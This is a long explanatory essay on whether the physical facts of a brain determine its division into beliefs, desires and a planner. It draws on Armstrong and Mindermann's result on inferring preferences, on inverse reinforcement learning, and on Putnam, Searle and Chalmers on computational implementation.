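# Why the physical structure of a brain admits many divisions into beliefs, desires and planning

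## What it means to divide a brain into beliefs, values and a planner

People usually explain one another's actions by what the actor believes and wants. Philosophers of mind, psychologists and some AI researchers have built on this habit a model in which an agent consists of beliefs, desires (or values) and a planner that turns the two into action. A decomposition is one way of dividing an agent into these parts so that together they produce its behavior.

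According to one line of argument, even complete knowledge of the neurons in someone's head, the connections between them and everything that travels along those connections would not show which parts were the person's values, which were beliefs and which were planning. The physical structure is compatible with many such divisions, and choosing one requires interpretive assumptions that go beyond the physical facts. Similar, older arguments exist in the philosophy of language and of computation. The recent form comes from people who wanted machines to learn what humans value.

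### One errand, three roles

A woman sees a grey sky, takes an umbrella from the hall cupboard and leaves for work. The everyday explanation is that she believes rain is coming, an umbrella keeps rain off and hers is in the cupboard, and that she wants to arrive dry. The planner is whatever in her turns these beliefs and this desire into action, including its flaws. If she takes the umbrella out of habit even on days when she drives from one garage to another, a fair description attributes this to a flaw in her planner rather than to a desire to carry umbrellas.

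Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the standard account, on which a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If the sky clears, the woman's belief about rain was false and she ought to drop it. If the wind wrecks her umbrella and she gets soaked, her wish to be dry is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

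The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round a town buying things from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The two pieces of paper could match word for word. One is a list and the other a record because of how each man uses his paper, so examining the papers alone would not show which is which.

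Defining beliefs and desires by how they ought to fit the world raises a further problem. In John Searle's version, which Kissine (2007) summarises, the mind is responsible for a false belief because it failed to fit the world, and the world is responsible for an unsatisfied desire. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that philosophers should understand the whole distinction normatively, in terms of what a state is supposed to do. A microscope can show what a cell does, but it is harder to establish whether anything physical also determines what the cell is supposed to do. Some theories try to answer this by appealing to evolutionary history.

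Beliefs, desires and planning need not each have their own part of the brain. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and mind, used the honeybee's dance as an example. A bee that follows a dance acquires an inner state that both represents where the nectar is and steers the bee's flight there. Millikan saw no reason to posit a belief about nectar, a separate desire for it and a further decision to fly. If she is right, there is no boundary in the bee's brain between the belief and the desire.

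The roles also depend on one another. On the most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. Because this definition includes belief, it implies that nobody can identify the woman's wish to be dry without some view of what she thinks umbrellas do.

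### Why anyone would look inside

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. An observer who has only behaviour to go on can therefore defend almost any claim about what the animal wants by changing the claim about what it believes. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives the example of a monkey-like animal that screams at an eagle. Perhaps it hoped to make a meal of the eagle and believed that screaming would kill the bird.

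Bennett thought that this was absurd and that observers could rule it out on principled grounds. An animal's beliefs depend on its surroundings, and experimenters can check what it is able to sense. Its basic desires stay fairly constant, apart from changes with a visible cause such as a large meal, so an observer can check the desires attributed today against tomorrow's behaviour. Both checks apply to the umbrella example. Perhaps the woman expects sunshine and is carrying the umbrella to lend to a colleague. An observer could find out whether that explanation holds by watching her for a month, including the weeks when the colleague is away.

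But Bennett's tests rely on his guiding idea that "the animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants", which is an assumption about the planner. Without this assumption, the woman could want to get wet, know what umbrellas do, and have a planner that reliably picks the option she wants least. Her beliefs would still track the weather and her desire would stay constant, so she would pass both of Bennett's tests. No further observation of her behaviour could distinguish her from a sensible woman who wants to stay dry, because both would do the same thing every morning, whatever the weather.

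Engineers have run into this problem too. A reward function represents desires formally by assigning a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a person's reward function from their behavior, so that a machine can pursue the same ends. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), rewards generally cannot be identified robustly in this way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete map from situations to actions (a policy) has no unique division into planner and reward function, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this.

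Asking people what they prefer, instead of watching what they do, doesn't avoid the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that any method for approximating a person's reward function from feedback must assume, explicitly or implicitly, a model of how people arrive at their preferences. A tick made by mistake in a hurry looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

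The woman who wants to be dry and the woman with the perverse planner behave alike, so the obvious way to tell them apart seems to be to look inside their brains. We would expect one brain to contain a step that reverses preferences.

### What a complete physical description contains

A full description of a brain would start with ion channels, the protein pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane and so control when a neuron fires. It would then cover the neurons, the wiring between them, the larger areas they form, and the activity of all these parts over time.

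*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and cannot yet be mapped this way. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) lists what such a map omits: how strongly each connection acts, how excitable each cell is, which chemical signals are currently adjusting the circuit, and how the connections change with learning. The argument about decompositions assumes the scientist has all of this information, because the argument would be uninteresting if the labels for beliefs, values and planner were missing only because the map was unfinished.

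Today's brain maps do have some labels. Human experts spent years verifying and annotating the fly's neurons, but their labels mostly sort cells into types, and the right number of types depends on the researcher's purpose. Kyllmann and Keesey expect a lasting split between "lumpers", who prefer fewer types, and "splitters", who prefer more. A theorist may need only two types, excitatory and inhibitory neurons, while an experimenter who wants to switch off a particular group needs hundreds.

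Brain areas also lack agreed boundaries. Constable (2026) reports in *Structure–function relationships across scales* that no species has a consensus atlas. At least six are in common use for macaques, and human atlases usually divide the brain into 100 to 400 regions but sometimes into 5,000. Borders that researchers draw by function also shift with what the person is doing, reliably enough that the borders alone can predict the task. Constable's survey rules out a simple picture in which anatomy supplies a finished set of components and scientists only have to identify what each one does. But disagreement about where to draw the borders may only mean that the science is young, and an atlas with 5,000 regions could be right.

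Labels like "belief" and "value" come from outside the study of the brain. According to *Language and/or memory*, cognitive neuroscience presupposes a list of mental capacities (language, memory, attention and so on) before it turns to the brain. Evidence about the brain can correct the list to some extent, but Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe a circle in the procedure. To find out whether two tasks draw on the same capacity, researchers check whether the tasks engage the same neural mechanism. To judge whether two mechanisms are the same, they must decide which physical differences matter and where a mechanism ends and its background begins. The natural criterion for those decisions is an idea of what the mechanism is *for*. Francken and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this circle, and expect scientists to go round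 it repeatedly and revise as they go.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Suppose, then, that two researchers disagree about which of two decompositions is right. Their disagreement could be of two quite different kinds.

In a terrace of ten identical houses whose building records have burned, one house was finished first, though perhaps nobody will ever know which. The evidence leaves the answer underdetermined, but there is still a fact of the matter. If nobody has ever numbered the houses, however, it is indeterminate which of them is number one. Surveying the bricks won't help, because there is nothing to discover until someone chooses an end to count from.

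The contrast between underdetermination and indeterminacy comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* starts with two incompatible accounts that fit all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. For Quine, the relevant facts were physical. He thought that rival theories in natural science were underdetermined and that rival translations of a language were indeterminate, because two translation manuals could agree with every physical fact and still disagree with each other.

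The result about behaviour therefore shows only that what a person does is not enough to determine how to divide their brain into beliefs, values and a planner. Physical facts about the brain might still determine whether the woman wants to be dry or has a perverse planner. Showing that those facts are not enough either requires two divisions that agree with every fact about the brain, including what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

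### How much freedom is left

The claim that the brain doesn't determine its division into beliefs, values and a planner can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The most extreme reading is that any labelling fits. One could call the activity of a woman's left thumb her belief about the rain, and the description would work given a contrived enough mapping between thumb movements and beliefs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made claims of this kind about computation, using a rock and a wall as their respective examples. If they were right and the same held for minds, talk of beliefs and values would have no physical content.

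The claim that several *good* labellings fit is much more modest. This reading rules out the thumb and nearly every other proposal, because a good labelling has to respect how the parts affect one another and what would happen if they changed. A few labellings pass every such test and still differ, perhaps in whether they assign the umbrella habit to the planner or to the woman's values.

Alternatively, one labelling may fit best, but only given a structural assumption, meaning a stated premise about what beliefs, desires or planners are like. One example is Bennett's premise that basic desires stay fairly constant. Another is that people mostly pursue what they want, which rules out the labelling on which the woman wants to get wet. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such premises are necessary and that observations alone cannot yield them. That doesn't make them arbitrary. Bennett defended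 his on evolutionary grounds, arguing that an animal whose basic desires changed rapidly and without outward sign would be unpredictable, and that evolution has left no such animals. The interesting dispute is then whether these premises are further facts about brains or decisions about how to use a word.

A view opposed to all three is that a complete causal account of the brain would leave nothing to interpret, just as a physiologist who knows how every valve and fibre of a heart moves has no further choice to make about which organ pumps the blood. The dominant position in the philosophy of action, largely through Donald Davidson's influence, is that beliefs and desires *cause* behaviour. If so, the woman's wish to be dry is among the causes of her walk to the cupboard, and a complete list of causes includes it. The scientist could find it by experiment. A state that changes when the forecast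 changes is a good candidate for the belief. A state that holds steady, and whose removal leaves the woman indifferent to getting wet, is a good candidate for the desire.

Neuroscientists can sometimes infer what neurons do from their wiring. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a group of neurons in the fly's visual system that researchers predicted, from wiring alone, would help detect shapes, and recordings from live flies later confirmed this. Those cells sit close to the eye, so their wiring ties them to light, but values have no such direct link to the outside world. Still, the philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder have both treated desire as a natural kind that brain research can identify, though they disagree about what the relevant brain system does.

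A more radical ally would say that if the everyday categories match nothing in the brain, scientists should replace them. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, thinks a neat match is unlikely and discusses replacement as one option. The causal view would be much stronger with even one case in which people who started from different assumptions had to accept the same labelling once they knew all the physical facts. It would be seriously weakened if two people could agree on all those facts, including what the system would have done under other conditions, and still defend different labels without either making a mistake.

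## An agent whose module labels have been erased

The woman who carries an umbrella even on days when she drives from one garage to another can be simplified to an agent who makes only that choice. It rains every day. Each morning is either a walking day or a driving day, and she either takes the umbrella or leaves it at home. Her choice today has no effect on tomorrow, so she never needs to look ahead. She takes the umbrella on both kinds of day. This is her complete policy, so an observer who knows it can predict everything she will do.

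Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent like this with a reward function R, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore also specifies how the woman would behave if she wanted other things. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

### Four pairs and one policy

On the intended reading, the woman likes to stay dry and mildly dislikes carrying an umbrella she won't use. Her planner is flawed because it doesn't check what kind of day it is. It adds up each action's reward over both kinds of day and picks the action with the larger total. Taking the umbrella scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and leaving it scores −1 + 0 = −1, so she takes it every day. On driving days, her reward is 0.2 lower than if she had left it.

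Three other pairs produce the same behaviour:

| Pair | Reward on a walking day (take / leave) | Reward on a driving day (take / leave) | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / −1 | −0.2 / 0 | picks the action with the larger total over both days |
| Sign-flipped | −1 / 1 | 0.2 / 0 | picks the action with the smaller total |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | returns "take" for any reward function |
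| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | picks the action with the higher reward today |

The sign-flipped pair describes the woman with the perverse planner. The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). The indifferent woman wants nothing and follows a rule. The greedy woman gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does, and she pursues that reward perfectly.

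Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner ignores the reward function it is given. She would therefore take the umbrella whatever four numbers were in the third row of the table.

Inverse reinforcement learning already had milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but this is harmless because it also keeps the person's preferences in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear if an observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the table remains because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and the same four options recur in every new environment.

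Suppose a machine takes over the woman's decision and tries to serve her reward function without knowing what it is. The most it can lose on any morning is 2, by collecting −1 when 1 was available. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, it loses at least half of that maximum under some compatible reward function. Tossing a coin every morning loses exactly half on average, so the machine cannot guarantee a smaller loss than it would get by chance.

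### Why simplicity doesn't choose the sensible pair

Three of the four pairs look silly, and scientists usually rule out silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann used the most general formal version of this preference, which defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, the silly pairs are very simple.

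A short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Turning the policy into a silly pair also takes little extra code. The indifferent pair needs a few extra characters to wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, plus a zero for the reward function. The greedy pair needs a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, plus a loop that finds the largest of several numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate, along with a version of the greedy pair that has both signs reversed.

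Let c be the greatest length that such conversions can add to any pair. Converting the shortest compatible pair into a degenerate one gives a pair at most c longer, so degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. Flipping the signs of the intended pair also adds at most c, as does flipping them back, so the intended pair and its opposite differ in length by at most c.

The argument now depends on c being small, and the size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a thousand pages. Between any two languages the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c seems intuitively low in it, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their conversions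 use only loops, comparisons and minus signs, which ordinary languages express briefly. A language that made the intended pair short would need human ideas about motives built into it, so the choice of pair would come from those ideas.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy pair looks slow because it runs the policy once for every action it considers, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can detect that the code is only a wrapper around the policy and run the policy once. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair on walking days and the greedy pair on driving days.

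Occam's razor selects a wrong pair only if the sensible pair is also longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture, partly because formally defining "sensible" would already come close to solving the problem. In the umbrella case it is obvious, because the policy is one instruction and the intended pair needs four numbers and a rule. A real person's policy is enormous, so the comparison is much harder.

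Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument concerns biases. Under the intended pair, the woman's mistakes are worth 0 on walking days and 0.2 on driving days. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, she never makes a mistake. A sensible pair for a real person would imply a figure like this for every situation. It would also have to get differences between biases right. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. Any particular pair therefore contains information about whoever drew it up.

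One can accept all this and still resist the conclusion, because a sensible pair could be very long and also be the shortest way to produce the policy. If people have something like a reward function and a planner inside them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs, which wrap that program, would then be slightly longer. The same trick is possible in physics. Someone could divide the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity because of it.

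Armstrong answers that a sensible pair yields the record of the person's mistakes as well as the behaviour. Unless some short recipe extracts that record from behaviour, the sensible pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a recipe, but that is fairly weak evidence that none exists, so this half of the argument remains open. The result about the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on this half. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all, the sign-flipped pair is longer by at most a couple of minus signs, and a change of programming language could easily reverse so small a difference.

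### Opening the box

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) drew an agent as three connected boxes. Observations go into a beliefs box and a preferences box, and both feed an action selector, which produces an action. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a function that took the model and returned the beliefs, preferences and biases.

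Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can put the agent in any situation and see what it does, and so eventually learn its whole policy. White-box access also reveals the algorithm. The observer can run it step by step and see which part calls which, but every name in it is a random string. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which part holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences and which selects the action. A complete map of a brain and its activity would give white-box access.

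Many different programs produce the same behaviour, including some that do pointless extra calculations. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among those programs but fails for choosing the module labels.

Erasing the labels from the agent's diagram leaves two unnamed boxes that receive observations and feed a third. Nothing in the wiring distinguishes the first two, so an interpreter could label either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences". The interpreter could also move the borders, because the diagram doesn't fix how much of the program lies inside each box. Without removing any arrows, the interpreter could shrink the two input boxes until they only pass observations along, and let the action selector absorb the rest of the agent. The result is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler to describe than a sensible division because nobody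 has to specify where the interesting borders are. If the preferences box expands instead and the action selector shrinks to almost nothing, the result is the greedy planner.

The theorems cover behaviour but not inner workings. In them, a planner is only a mapping from reward functions to policies, with no internal steps. Armstrong's argument for extending the result to the algorithm is informal, but the umbrella agent is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the program in her head stores the numbers 1, −1, −0.2 and 0. It adds the first to the third and the second to the fourth, then compares the totals. If the first total is larger, she takes the umbrella. With white-box access, we can see all of this and also change a stored number to see what happens.

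The indifferent pair in its plain form, where her planner simply returns "take", fails because changing the numbers can change what she does. If we change the 1 to −1, the first total falls to −1.2, which is less than −1, and she leaves the umbrella at home. The greedy pair from the table also fails, because no step in the program checks what her policy is and assigns a 1 for following it.

The intended pair passes, and so does its opposite. Let the reward be the stored number with its sign reversed, and let the planner pick the smaller total. Each step of the program then has a counterpart in this reading, and any change to a stored number has the same consequences on both. The program contains a 1, but nothing in it determines whether a 1 stands for something good or something bad. (The ambiguity exists in hardware too, where the same logic gate can count as AND or as OR.)

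Variants of the two failed pairs also pass. If we draw the border of the reward function after the addition instead of before it, the reward function consists of two totals, 0.8 for taking the umbrella and −1 for leaving it, whatever the day, and the planner only picks the larger. On this reading the woman makes no mistake on driving days, because she likes having an umbrella with her. This is the greedy pair with different numbers, and it matches the program exactly. We could also draw the border around the whole program, call all of it the planner and leave the preferences box empty. Changing a stored number would then count as changing her planner.

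Looking inside the program narrows the options. If a reward function has to correspond to something in the program, it can no longer be just any four numbers. But several divisions remain, and they differ on whether she carries the umbrella on driving days out of habit or because she wants to.

### What would justify a label

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give a case in which looking inside someone's head seems to settle what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and reckon from her cards that she will win. Or she may be romantically interested in Bob, judge from his confidence that she will lose, and hope that his winning will put him in a good mood. The first motive corresponds to a program that estimates her chance of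 winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second corresponds to a program that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half.

Asking Alice what she wants may not work, because people have strong motives to lie about both sex and poker, as *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out. If we can read the program, we don't need to ask. Armstrong notes in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* that two algorithms with identical outputs can use different internal models. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he says that looking inside an algorithm gets around the theorem because of this difference.

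Alice's program folds to save money only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers a quantity in the program that changes with how confident Bob appears. It might track how good Bob's hand is. But if Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, she would take his confidence as a sign of poor cards, and the program would be folding in order to lose.

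Armstrong thinks that evidence can favour one label. If the quantity moved in the right direction each time Bob revealed his cards, or if it also rose when Alice's own cards were better, we would have good reason to call it an estimate of her chances. He expects that a rich enough program, well connected to the world, allows only a few sensible interpretations, far fewer than the diagram with erased labels suggests. The umbrella agent is misleading because its four numbers affect only one choice. If the same numbers also made the woman wince when rain ran down her neck, it would be harder to read them with the signs reversed, though only for someone who already assumes that wincing shows displeasure.

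Readers also raised two objections to Armstrong's proposal. One was that programs made of separate, reusable parts tend to be shorter, so simplicity might favour sensible borders after all. When hockey teams switch ends, for instance, a description that stores each team's goal separately from its tactics needs only one change. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a program shortest probably isn't the one that separates preferences from everything else, though he thought this was worth testing empirically. The objection does count somewhat against the conduits. If the woman's four numbers also governed whether she bought a raincoat, a program that stored them once would be shorter than one that repeated them, and that would be a reason to draw a border around them. But the sign-flipped pair has the same borders as the intended one, so modularity can't rule it out.

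The other objection was that preferences might not be a part of the system, but a function of many of its parts that only onlookers calculate. In that case, there was never a label to erase. Armstrong largely agrees. He considers attributing preferences a stance that people take towards an agent, and in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts humans perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he writes. The umbrella agent doesn't support a claim that strong, because several divisions fit her program but most of the divisions one could invent don't.

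### What each assumption excludes

Methods that recover a definite part of an agent from its behaviour fix the other parts in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is optimal, or nearly so, and works out the reward function. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extracts a model of the environment from an agent's policy, given the agent's goals and a limit on how far it falls short of them. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment, but makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

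Armstrong's remedy is to state such premises openly. He first called them normative assumptions, but later renamed them structural assumptions because they can concern beliefs and internal organisation as well as values. The weakest is that beliefs and preferences both respond to observations and feed the action selector. This rules out labels that don't fit the wiring at all, but it still allows the swap and the conduits.

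A more substantial assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so a new observation affects the preferences box less than the beliefs box. This rules out the swap. It doesn't rule out the sign-flipped pair, because the negative of a reward function changes exactly as fast as the original, or an empty preferences box, because that never changes. We also have to assume that preferences affect what the agent does, to exclude the empty box, and that people are at least weakly rational, to exclude the sign-flipped pair.

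Assuming too much rationality causes a different error. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* gives the example of a "bridging law" that assumes the human knows their own reward function and is noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip at random. This law fully specifies the planner. But the woman takes her umbrella on *every* driving day, and random slips would not be that consistent, so a machine using this law would conclude that she likes carrying it.

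Other assumptions make different evidence relevant. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that regret is bad and that people's words should mostly agree with their actions. If the woman curses her umbrella in the garage, either assumption counts against the interpretation that she likes having it with her.

Armstrong thinks that two bits of information would exclude all the degenerate pairs. But he worries that other pairs, almost as bad, would satisfy the new conditions, and that anyone who added enough conditions to exclude those too would have specified the right answer by hand. He describes an optimistic scenario that avoids this, in which a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach an algorithm the categories well enough for it to use everything psychologists have written about them. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are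 too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias.

Nobody knows which scenario describes human brains. Armstrong's best candidate is to treat people's judgements that situations in their mental models are "better" or "worse" as their preferences. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic replied that we would still need to decide which judgements are the person's own. Someone who imagines what a friend wants also has the friend's judgements in her head.

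Even assuming that preferences change slowly requires first deciding how to describe them. Someone who wants lunch at noon but not at two can be described as changing her preference within two hours or as having a constant preference for eating when hungry. Armstrong sees no clear distinction between the two descriptions, which is why his diagram has an arrow from observations to preferences.

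## Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The umbrella agent had a definite program, and examining it ruled out most of the possible divisions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle would have objected to the assumption that she had one, because both argued that the physical facts about an object don't settle which program it runs. If they were right, a scientist who knew every physical fact about a brain could interpret it as running a sensible planner, a perverse planner or a word processor, and none of those facts would count against any of these interpretations.

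Putnam and Searle were arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If rocks run every program, this theory implies that rocks have minds. Putnam, who had once defended the theory, concluded that it could not be the foundation for an account of the mind.

### From 12:00 to 12:07

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam presented his argument as a theorem about finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. In the simplest kind, the current state alone determines the next one. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, that lead to each other, so a run of seven steps goes ABABABA.

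A real object implements an automaton when its physical states correspond to the automaton's states and change as the rule requires. A blinking lamp implements Putnam's example if "lit" corresponds to A and "dark" to B. No two flashes are physically identical, because the bulb's temperature and wear vary, so "lit" groups together many physical states. Every implementation involves some such grouping, but Putnam's argument relies on grouping physical states however one likes.

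Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings constantly act on it, and he argues that these influences include natural clocks, so the rock is never in the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the range of states it passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s2 the range for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Because the rock never repeats a state, these ranges don't overlap. Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a corresponds to A and b to B, the rock has run the automaton that alternates between A and B.

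We could use the same seven ranges for a different automaton, one that runs ABCABCA, by grouping s1 with s4 and s7, s2 with s5, and s3 with s6. The same method would work for a description of seven minutes of someone's thinking, though it would need many more and much shorter intervals. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every automaton of this kind.

Searle reached a similar conclusion without a proof in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* A computer running WordStar, a word processor from the 1980s, goes through a pattern of electrical changes. The atoms in the wall behind it are also moving, and Searle thought that some pattern in their motion was bound to match WordStar's. Under the right interpretation, the wall would be running WordStar. Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought it wouldn't help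 anyone who hoped to discover a program in the brain. A circuit has 0s and 1s only because engineers decide that one voltage counts as 0 and another as 1. We might find objects in nature with the shape of a chair, Searle wrote, but nothing in nature functions as a chair unless someone uses it or regards it as one.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

An obvious complaint about Putnam's argument is that the states a and b, which he forms by joining physical states with "or", look like arbitrary jumbles. But Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that scientists join unlike states all the time. Countless arrangements of particles share the same thermal energy, and an ordinary computer's states are jumbles of electrical signals in different places. Some philosophers rely on an objective line between natural and unnatural states to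 rule out states like a and b. David Chalmers didn't think any such line could do this, and in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) he looked for a different mistake in the argument.

Chalmers objected that the rock's transitions were accidents. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and might have gone through states that belong to neither a nor b, while the lamp would have kept blinking. Putnam had argued that the rock's state in one minute does determine its state in the next, because a perfect mathematician who knew the rock's state and everything that acted on it could calculate what followed. Chalmers replied that this information includes whatever acts on the rock during the next minute, and that using it is no more interesting than noting that if we fix the next state, the next state will be fixed. He required that whenever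 the system is in state a, however it got there, it goes on to state b. He compared this requirement to gravity. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law.

This demand is the counterfactual constraint, and it also covers states that never occurred. The automaton's rule covers every possible run, but Putnam's method matches the rock to only one. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts at A never reaches them, so the method gives them no physical counterpart.

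Chalmers showed that a rock with a small addition satisfies the counterfactual constraint, although many philosophers had thought the constraint ruled the rock out and he had written as if it did. Suppose we strap a wristwatch to the rock. Its ticking mechanism is what Chalmers calls a clock, a component that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The adjustable ring around its face is a dial, a component that stays wherever someone sets it. With the ring at 1, let odd ticks correspond to A and even ticks to B. With the ring at 2, let odd ticks correspond to C and even ticks to D. If someone had set the ring to 2, the system would have run CDCD, even if a cloud had passed. The system now satisfies every counterfactual the automaton requires, and the same method works for any automaton without inputs.

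Chalmers took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each one consists of a few unbranching paths that end in loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but his own states would have been different under other circumstances.

### Adding inputs

An automaton with inputs can branch. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses a vending machine that sells a Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It needs three states, one for each amount of credit that it can hold:

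| Credit | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| 5 cents | 10 cents | None, and a Coke |
| 10 cents | None, and a Coke | None, a Coke and 5 cents change |

Putnam accepted that we can't assign inputs and outputs as freely as inner states. A rock doesn't sell Coke, for example. He therefore made a narrower claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrates this claim with two machines. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 in either case. On Putnam's claim, the simple machine also implements the complicated one.

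This claim is a much more serious problem than the one about the rock for anyone asking what is in a brain. If Putnam is right, a scientist with white-box access learns nothing beyond the person's policy, because every inner process that would produce the same behaviour is equally present in the brain. Putnam concluded that a theory of mind based on inner organisation would amount to a theory based on behaviour alone.

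The wristwatch can't rescue this claim, because it ticks the same way whichever coin goes into the slot. Chalmers repaired the claim by adding a record of the inputs, which he called an input memory. Suppose a machine delivers the right Cokes and also scratches a mark on a metal plate for each coin, in order. Every possible sequence of coins leaves the plate in a different state, and we can pair each state with the credit that the table gives for that sequence. After 5, 10 and 5 cents, for example, the credit is 5 cents. A system with the right behaviour, an input memory and a dial meets every counterfactual for every automaton with that behaviour. So the machine that always prints 0 does implement the prime-tester if it has these two additions. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but thought he had to accept it. On the theory that Putnam attacked, two people who behaved alike would have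 the same mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

### Automata with parts

The trick works because each state in these automata is a single item with no inner structure. Chalmers therefore turned to combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of parts, [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each part has its own set of values, and the rule determines each part's next value from the current values of the parts and the input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system needs a separate component for each part. Its transitions must also follow the rule for every combination of values, including combinations that have never occurred.

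Suppose a system has three components and each keeps its own record of the inputs. Changing the contents of two components would not affect what the third does next. This almost certainly fails to match the automaton, because the next value of one part usually depends on the others. To get every combination right, each component has to record the previous contents of all three, plus the new input, so every record triples in length at each step. After 100 steps each record is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times its original length, and Chalmers points out that the system would soon be larger than the known universe. If the automaton had one part for each of a brain's 86 billion neurons, the records would grow by a factor of 86 billion at every step and pass 5 × 10^47 times their original length within five steps.

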